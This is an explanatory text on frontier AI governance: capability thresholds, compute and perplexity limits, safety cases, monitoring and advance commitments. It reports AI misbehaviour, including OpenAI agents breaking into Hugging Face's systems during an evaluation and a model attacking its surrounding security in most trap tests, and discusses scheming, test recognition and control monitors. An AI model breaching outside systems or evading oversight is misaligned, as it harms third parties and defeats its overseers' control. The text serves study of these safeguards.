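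The companies differ over which abilities are dangerous enough to need a threshold. A model that could break into almost any computer would reach OpenAI's Critical level, but Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to carry out sabotage. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

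Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually precise. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

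Even a threshold this precise is hard to apply when the measurement is so uncertain. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is right at the threshold, but its range extends well above and below it. METR's baseline also ended in October 2025, while Anthropic's definition requires a baseline from before AI contributed much to research.

Google DeepMind explains its buffer most fully. Its "early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to a threshold, and an "alert threshold" should go off if the model might reach the threshold itself before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold. When the alert goes off, staff and outside experts examine the model more closely. If they find that it is still far from the real threshold and the risk is acceptable, the company may reset the alert. This is reasonable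 because early alerts will produce false alarms, but it also lets a company move an alert threshold that is delaying a product release.

To judge a model's ability to do AI research, Google DeepMind also uses its own rate of progress as evidence. Terrorists might try harder than the company's testers to get weapons advice out of a model, but the company doubts that any outsider will put much more effort than it does into using models for AI research. This in effect sets *e* in the formula above at about one for this ability.

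The framework requires no safeguards against misuse for internal use or further development, except security for the model's parameters. Its rules on automated research and misalignment do cover high-risk internal use. OpenAI's July 2026 incident happened during internal testing, so a threshold that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the lower level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind itself describes its assessments as partly subjective, and they can also consider marginal risk by comparing a model with its rivals. At all three companies, staff set the thresholds in advance but measure abilities only once there is a model to test.

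### Thresholds in law

A developer can check before training whether a model will exceed a limit on computing power. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The planned model in the discussion of scaling laws would have ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data, or 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, its training would take 6 × 700 billion × 14 trillion operations, or about 5.9 × 10²⁵. That is nearly six times the European threshold but below the Californian one. European law requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed its threshold. Because the developer can do this calculation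 from its plans, the notice can be due before training begins.

The two laws use these figures mainly to decide which developers have extra duties. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists both among the laws that built on the companies' own frameworks, and California requires large developers to publish such a framework. Computing power would be harder to use as a measure of danger, because better methods let later models do the same things with less of it, so a fixed limit lets through more capable models every year.

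### What happened when models reached thresholds

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this.

This is a good rule because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the company had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, every weakness in the tests would have been a reason to delay the safeguards. The rule was also fairly easy to apply, since the safeguards were ready and the company could still release the model.

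Anthropic found it harder to be as cautious about automated research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was only a partial precaution, because Anthropic responded to the doubt with more analysis but did not treat the threshold as crossed.

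OpenAI faced a similar decision six months later. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

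The finding had immediate effects. OpenAI halted internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this works. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. (OpenAI had also paused some training after the July incident.)

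By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how quickly a proxy can stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in its training data. The company built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer itself, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

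Testing the model on a set of known flaws could not have shown this much, so OpenAI was right to rely on experts as well. It still had to judge whether the results covered "many" critical systems. That word is vague, and a company keen to release its model could have read the definition more narrowly.

OpenAI decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced hacking abilities. In tests that tried to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model have to catch the rest. OpenAI also set traps that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but nobody could have obtained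 them before Astra was built, and Astra may have recognised the traps.

The threshold led OpenAI to act before release, which is its main purpose. It was less successful as a control on development. The Critical level requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI discovered Astra's capabilities only after they were advanced enough to cause concern. OpenAI had released its first model rated High for cybersecurity only in February, so it had about six months between the two levels.

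The July incident had already shown the danger of setting a threshold too high. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do. Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI now plans to revise its framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

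### Pachocki's limit on prediction error

Three months later, Pachocki proposed a different kind of threshold, based on log-perplexity (prediction error). Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a network to predict a very large body of data, and that surprising new abilities emerge mainly as the predictions improve. On this view, companies should track log-perplexity and use it to agree on shared safety standards.

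OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of its models after pretraining, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a newer internal model. Raschka notes that the company measured it on computer code held back from training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) describes the curve. Log-perplexity improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3, had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, and was lower still in the internal model.

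Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, the level at which a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and warns that current tests may not cover them. He also expects that models will more often recognise when they are being trained or tested, and that the main methods of checking their alignment will get worse, including chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

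Under the proposal, by the time developers first use models in this range, they should have agreed on how to evaluate them, how to attack the models' safety cases to find flaws, and what to make public. They should also commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Once the milestone is reached, the industry would set the next limit.

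This threshold has no threat model or bottleneck ability. That is partly an advantage, since a limit on general ability could protect people from dangers nobody has thought to test for. But it also means nobody can check whether the limit is in the right place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki concedes the same about the next window. The figure of 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from recent progress, and dangerous abilities could appear before or well after it.

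### The tokenizer problem

Companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* reports that the same file of code became 681 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer and 1,178 with Anthropic's newest one. Smaller tokens are easier to predict. After "choco", for example, "late" is almost certain.

Two companies' models might predict the same text equally well, each with a total error of 900 nats, the unit of error when the logarithm is natural. The total is the sum of the errors on all the tokens, which equals −log of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. One company's tokenizer cuts the text into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,700. The text is 5,000 bytes long (computers store each ordinary English character as one byte).

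| | 1,300 tokens | 1,700 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 900 nats | 900 nats |
| Error per token | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Error per byte | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The two models predict the text equally well, but their error per token puts one inside Pachocki's window and the other far past it. A limit of 0.68 nats per token would stop the first company at a total error of 884 nats and the second at 1,156, with a much weaker model. The number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so dividing by bytes removes the difference. A limit of 884 / 5,000, or about 0.177 nats per byte, would stop both companies at the same total error.

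David Manheim raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Because Anthropic uses more tokens per word, a simple comparison would make its models look much closer to any limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, but Manheim's complaint was that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting. Even with the adjustment, companies would have to agree on a text to measure and make sure that none of them had trained on it.

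### Whether loss is a better measure than computing power

A limit on perplexity, like a forecast from pretraining alone, doesn't account for what developers add later. OpenAI's own curve was almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so such a limit would have reflected almost none of the progress in that period, when OpenAI's models learned to reason in writing and became far more capable.

Ivanov tried to measure the gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The study covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released over 18 months, and measured error in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Among models with the same error, scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit on perplexity (margin of error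 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could not improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

Lower error does not always mean a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity will sometimes pick the less accurate one. For example, two models might answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine questions and 1% on the tenth, so it gets nine right. The second gives it 60% on seven questions and 40% on three, so it gets seven right. Yet the first model's average error is 0.92 and the second's is 0.63, because the first model's single confident mistake adds so much to its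 average.

A developer could exploit this. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Manheim agrees deliberate cheating would be simple, but thinks most other measures would be easier to game. An outside inspector with access to the model could probably catch crude tricks like these.

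The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-back data. Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's results suggest this matters less than it might seem, because errors on code, web pages and other text were closely related across the open models.

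The best argument for perplexity is that the obvious alternative, computing power, is worse. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who is unsure that perplexity is exactly right but considers it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If two companies use the same amount of computing power for training but one has better methods, only a limit on perplexity would distinguish the more capable model. Stein-Perlman still prefers limits on computing power, because it is needed for research as well as training. Under a limit on perplexity, researchers could keep improving their methods, and anyone who later ignored the limit, or stole those methods, could jump far past it.

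Developers can also forecast perplexity with scaling laws, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so a perplexity limit could block a training run before it started. But Pachocki's window is only 0.02 wide, about 3% of the error being forecast. When researchers extended the Chinchilla formula far beyond its data, its forecasts were off by 9% on average. That would be about 0.06 here, three times the width of the window. A company with good data of its own should do better, but it would still need a buffer.

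The companies would also need to know when they could go past the limit. Pachocki asks for a concrete milestone, but "a successor to CoT [chain-of-thought] monitors" does not specify how often the new monitors must catch a misbehaving model, or who would test them. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. Unless the companies agree on a test for the milestone before they reach the limit, each will have a commercial reason to decide that its own monitoring is good enough.

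## Safety cases written before training

Crossing a threshold means that a developer needs safeguards. Someone then has to argue, in a safety case, that the safeguards are good enough for the work to go ahead. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that AI companies and their regulators could use them too.

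### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and a setting. The company that plans an agent for businesses might claim that the agent has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year on sale. The setting is that customers reach the agent only through the company's own servers, after an identity check. The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence, such as a test of the filter, supports those smaller claims. If someone steals the model's parameters and publishes them, the setting no longer holds and the company needs a new case, even though the model is the same.

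*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides building a safety case into six steps. The developer describes what it wants to run and where, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and shows that its assumptions about the setting are true. It then divides the system into subsystems, such as one agent together with the program that monitors it, and estimates the chance that each would cause a listed outcome on its own. Finally, it looks for harm that several subsystems could cause together. This last step can matter as much as the rest because a company may run millions of copies of a model.

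The assessors can put a probability on each claim and combine the probabilities. Suppose the agent's case lists three routes to catastrophe, with these invented figures: 2 in 10,000 for theft of the parameters, 3 in 10,000 for a customer getting past the filter, and 4 in 10,000 for the agent acting on its own. The total is at most 9 in 10,000, just under the limit, even if the routes are related. But the sum covers only the routes on the list. If copies of the agent working together add another 2 in 10,000, the true total could be over the limit, and checking the three figures would not reveal this.

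### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Testers design proxy tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do, then train the model on human demonstrations of them. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence of inability, provided the testers have thought of the routes to harm that an attacker would.

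In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous if left alone, but argues that the restrictions and monitoring around it would stop it from causing a catastrophe. The developer doesn't have to know the model's propensities, because the assessors assume that some users and some copies of the model will try their best to cause a catastrophe. A team of testers plays the part of these users and copies.

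In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, AI advisers judge the system safe, and the developer shows that their judgement is at least as reliable as human experts'.

A developer could have the following evidence at each stage.

| Argument | Before training | During training | After training |
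|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Capability forecasts; tests of earlier models | Capability tests on checkpoints | Proxy tasks, after extra training on them |
| Control | Design of the restrictions; trials against existing models | Trials against checkpoints; record of alerts | Trials against the finished model; record of alerts in use |
| Trustworthiness | Training plan; behaviour of similar models | Behaviour and internal activity of checkpoints | Behaviour in varied tests and in use; internal activity |
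| Deference | Advisers' past accuracy; their opinion of the plan | Their opinion of checkpoints | Their opinion of the finished model, later compared with events |

Before training, all the direct evidence concerns something other than the new model, such as the plan, the building or an earlier model. Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to make at this stage, because developers can forecast abilities better than behaviour. But the argument weakens as models improve. In the earlier hacking example, the danger began when a model could handle tasks that take a specialist 40 hours. If forecasters expect a planned model to reach four hours, the argument holds even if they have underestimated it by a factor of almost ten. If they expect 13 hours, it holds only up to a factor of three, and if they expect 40, it has already failed. At tenfold annual growth, the forecast would rise from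 four hours to 40 in a year.

This has already happened to Anthropic with chemical and biological weapons and to OpenAI with hacking, so both had to base their safety arguments on their safeguards instead. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected the same to happen with loss of control. It considered capability tests sufficient for the models of the time only because those models lacked the abilities needed to escape human control irreversibly.

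Clymer and colleagues expect developers to base their safety arguments first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference. Developers will then lose the inability argument, which is the one they can best support before training, and will need arguments that depend more on how the network turns out after training. Control also gets harder as models become more capable, since a stronger model may get around restrictions that held a weaker one.

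Trustworthiness is even harder to establish, because a rare input that testing missed may trigger a disaster, and a model might behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably require fundamental research advances.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a case for an agent trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. The developer would have to show that the agent has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent will not become much less honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Before training, a developer could use small models to study whether good debaters are mostly honest, and could choose a tolerant setting. It could not know whether the agent had become good at debating,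 and further training during use is supposed to preserve the agent's honesty. The sketch would become a convincing case only if researchers solved several open problems. In *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, Apollo Research and its partners sketched a case about models that secretly work against their developers, and they too thought their sketch lacked crucial details that a strong case would need.

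One advantage of deferring to AI advisers when assessing a model before training is that the advisers already exist, so a developer can ask them to predict the results of many training runs and score their predictions. But the new model will probably be more capable than the advisers, and they may share the model's flaws if the same company trained them in the same way. The developer also needs a separate argument that the advisers are trustworthy.

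Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments on whether developers could make them soon, how much confidence the arguments could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three.

### Who has to prove what, and when

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a company must show regulators that its activities keep risks below set limits, both before development and before deployment. A company that can't show this would not be allowed to proceed. The proposal is close to Tegmark's position in the debate with Ball, but gives more detail about the limits and the evidence.

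Regulators would set a limit for each type of risk. The paper's illustrative limits include one in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper gives no time period for these, so a regulator would have to add one. It also cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI is 10% to 25%. His estimate covers AI as a whole rather than one developer, but even 10% is 10,000 times the limit for loss of control.

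The proposal has three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from the way developers train it. To test cognitive evidence, regulators could give a developer 100 models that behave identically in a set of situations. These would include some models trained to disobey when nobody was paying attention, and the developer would have to pick those out from their internal activity alone. This is a good test because a developer whose tools don't work would fail it visibly.

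A developer could pass this test before training a new model, which would show that its tools work on existing models. Other behavioural and cognitive evidence requires the model itself, so before development the case has to rest mainly on developmental evidence. The best developmental evidence would be a design with proven guarantees, which the leading companies' systems do not have. The developer could also submit operational evidence about its information security, safety culture and emergency plans. Regulators can check these in advance, but good emergency plans don't show that the risk of an emergency is below one in 100,000.

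A strict affirmative safety requirement would therefore stop development of any system for which an inability argument fails. Signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* might welcome this. A regulator who did not want that result would have to accept weaker evidence or higher risk limits, and should say so.

### Why training needs a safety case of its own

Most writing on safety cases has focused on release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, is about arguments that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had a similar focus. In May 2026, it applied risk assessments to the company's released models, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might evade oversight.

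A safety case written for release could not have prevented the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

Developers also have to treat training and testing as a setting that the safety case covers. No customers are involved, but the agents may run code, use tools and work close to the company's own research computers. The model also changes while the safety case is in force, so a case that holds in the first week of training may not hold in the fifth. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, points out that safety engineers in other fields start the safety case process at the beginning of development and continue it until they retire the system.

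Engineers first draw a boundary around the system that contains everything the designer is responsible for. If they draw it too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks. Long doubts that engineers know how to take steps like this for a highly capable AI, because they soon run into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. The July incident suggests that an evaluation's boundary has to include anything the agents could reach if the restrictions failed.

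### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after the incident. In August, it said it would first do smaller runs to check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. On 28 September, it published guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

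Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, describes three things the documentation must cover:

- *Alignment training.* The team reviews its data and its scoring procedures, repairs tasks that a model could cheat on, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment.* The team secures both the isolated environments in which the model runs and the research computers that host them. Testers keep attacking these defences to find flaws, and the company stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
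- *Monitoring.* The monitors must catch most misbehaviour of known types, and staff must respond to high-priority alerts within a fixed time.

Another staff member then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to this report. The case next goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

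This is a stronger check than OpenAI had under its 2025 framework, which let the company's leaders reject an internal advisory group's recommendations. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, a majority vote would stop the run half the time, while giving each reviewer a veto would stop it 87.5% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller because the reviewers all read the same document and work for the same company. The dissenting report helps because it gives them a second document, written for a different purpose.

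If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the run pauses automatically, so nobody has to make an unpopular decision in the middle of the night. But this rule doesn't help if the monitors miss the problem, or if someone acknowledges the alert and wrongly dismisses it. OpenAI's August rules partly cover the second case, because staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

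A new discovery that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Ifeng's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, including data it generated or scored for other models. This is sensible because a flaw could otherwise pass into a model whose safety case does not mention it.

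Under the guidelines, a team makes its safety argument before release, but after it has started building the system. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained network, which the team can test, and a team that wants to continue a run can also test its checkpoints. These tests make the safety case much easier to support than one based only on a plan. As of late September, OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations and expected to change them.

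### Westover's critique

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 30 November 2026) criticises using safety cases to decide how fast AI should advance. In the version Westover considers, a company that wants to deploy a model must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

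Westover's first objection is that blocking deployments comes too late. A driver heading towards a cliff should brake before reaching the edge, even if they know exactly where it is, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company close to building a dangerous model also has methods worth stealing, and a thief could use them even if the company never deployed anything. Other companies and countries may not believe a promise to stop later, and when the moment comes they may have too little time to agree on a joint pause. Blocking deployments could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave.

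The second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for the safety of a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement calls, which would be confusing and controversial, and companies would be under great pressure to keep going. Westover expects companies to continue much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

Westover also has some smaller worries. Auditors could favour some companies over others if nobody can write down a clear standard. The rule could also stop companies for too long, delaying AI's benefits and letting an adversary get ahead. Westover would rather slow AI research now by simpler means, such as making companies wait before they use new models in research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

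There is good evidence of pressure to release models on time. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, describes two employees who emailed top executives months before the July incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

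Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. In August 2026, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to find its own argument convincing.

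Safety cases have failed in this way before. In 2006 a British military aircraft that had a safety case, a Nimrod, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

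### How far the answers go

The objection about timing is the easiest to answer, at least in part. A developer can write a safety case for training as well as for deployment, as the affirmative safety approach requires and as OpenAI has begun to do. Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about deployment, but thought developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing to train. One of their example claims is that a model's parameters will not leave the server, so a case can also cover theft of the model, and it could cover theft of research methods in the same way. But a case for one training run can't settle how fast the whole field should move, or convince a rival that a company will stop.

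*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The risk assessments that Anthropic has long supported apply to commercially released models, so on their own they would come as late as Westover fears. The last two principles do not depend on release, and Westover's first objection is much weaker against all five together than against safety cases alone.

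Amodei does not really answer the objection that nobody knows how to make a safety case before training. He writes in his essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Requiring a risk assessment by law does not make the assessment accurate.

Writers on safety cases mostly agree with Westover about how much is currently known. They would put the burden of proof on the developer, so that work stops if the developer has no convincing argument for safety. In principle, this fully addresses the lack of knowledge. Westover fears both that safety cases will stop companies for too long and that they will stop nobody. Either could happen, because if no one can make a convincing case, a strict auditor will block every dangerous model and a lenient one will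 approve them all. The dispute is therefore about whether auditors can stay strict under pressure.

Clymer and colleagues want an outside team to write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for evaluators to read alongside the developer's safety case. They compare this to putting the AI on trial. They want regulators to fund the outside teams so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. They are responding to Haddon-Cave and Leveson, who warned that safety arguments often omit important dangers without reviewers noticing. OpenAI's dissenting report is a version of the risk case written by one of the company's own employees.

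They also suggest turning guidelines into hard standards where possible, which would leave less room for favouritism. In aviation, a navigation system may have to estimate the aircraft's position to within ten nautical miles at a stated reliability. A regulator could already require that monitors cover every training run and that staff answer alerts within 30 minutes. But these standards, like the positive statements Ball described, apply to the model's surroundings, and nobody has an equivalent for the model's own behaviour.

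Outside evaluators can help only if they have enough information. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes how six people reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. They had limited contact with the company, mostly to clarify what its main claim meant. At the recent pace, METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, would have grown by nearly 80% in those three months. A company with a finished model would be reluctant to wait that long, so it makes sense for evaluators to start work during training.

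The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would do this, with access like that of employees. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting big tech to regulate itself. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and OpenAI let in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

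So far, though, the companies decide which outside evaluators to let in. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a breach of trust and not for raising safety concerns. METR's inclusion among the four groups is a good sign, but an evaluator that needs a company's invitation has some reason not to offend it.

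Legal liability could discourage companies from writing weak safety cases just to win approval. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. A company whose weak safety case had passed an audit could then still be sued if its carelessness caused harm. This deterrent works only for harms that leave someone able to sue and a company able to pay, which excludes the worst ones.

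The wording of the law will matter too. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill by Anthropic. The other trigger for blocking a model would be a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The invented attack on hospitals, with 1,000 deaths, would easily qualify. But if a regulator has to demonstrate the threat before it can block a model, the company benefits when evidence is missing, which is the opposite of affirmative safety.

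Embedded evaluators could have repeated and published the warnings that OpenAI's executives ignored before July. This would have made the warnings harder to ignore, but the executives could still have gone ahead unless someone outside the company had the power to stop the tests.

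## Committing in advance to stop or wait

A safety case protects people only if someone stops the work when the case fails. By then, the company has usually paid for most of the training run, and a rival may be weeks from releasing a similar system.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and will bring in $1.5 billion (invented figures). Cancelling it before it starts costs the company its $500 million profit. Once the company has spent $900 million, it needs only another $100 million to earn the $1.5 billion, so cancelling costs $1.4 billion. The cost of stopping has nearly tripled, though the model is no less dangerous. People also hate to waste money they have already spent. A company that chooses its response before the run starts avoids some of this pressure to continue.

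### If-then commitments

In the 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, described if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated protective step if a stated capability appears. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that users can't easily get that help. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release, or if necessary development, until they are.

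People who disagree about what future models will be able to do can still agree on such a promise. Those who doubt that any model will have the ability that triggers it expect the promise to require little more than testing, and those who expect such a model next year get a plan for responding to it.

A promise like this needs a trigger, an action, a judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and a penalty for breaking the promise. The company planning an agent for businesses could use the alarm level worked out earlier, and stop training if the model exploits half of the software flaws that a specialist needs 4.7 hours to exploit. It would resume once its filter stopped 99.9% of a test team's attacks. An outside evaluator would run both tests. The company would also put down a deposit, which it would lose if it kept training after the trigger. Late in the run, when stopping costs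 $1.4 billion, a $500 million deposit would be too small to make the company keep its promise, but a $2 billion deposit would be enough.

### A game between two developers

A deposit helps a company resist the temptation to continue, but it doesn't protect the company from a rival that never made the promise. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to go ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

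| | B holds | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B do better if both hold (3 points each) than if both go ahead (1 point each), because holding gives them time to make their systems safe. But whatever B does, A gains a point by going ahead (4 instead of 3 if B holds, 1 instead of 0 if B goes ahead). The same is true for B, so both go ahead and get 1 point each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

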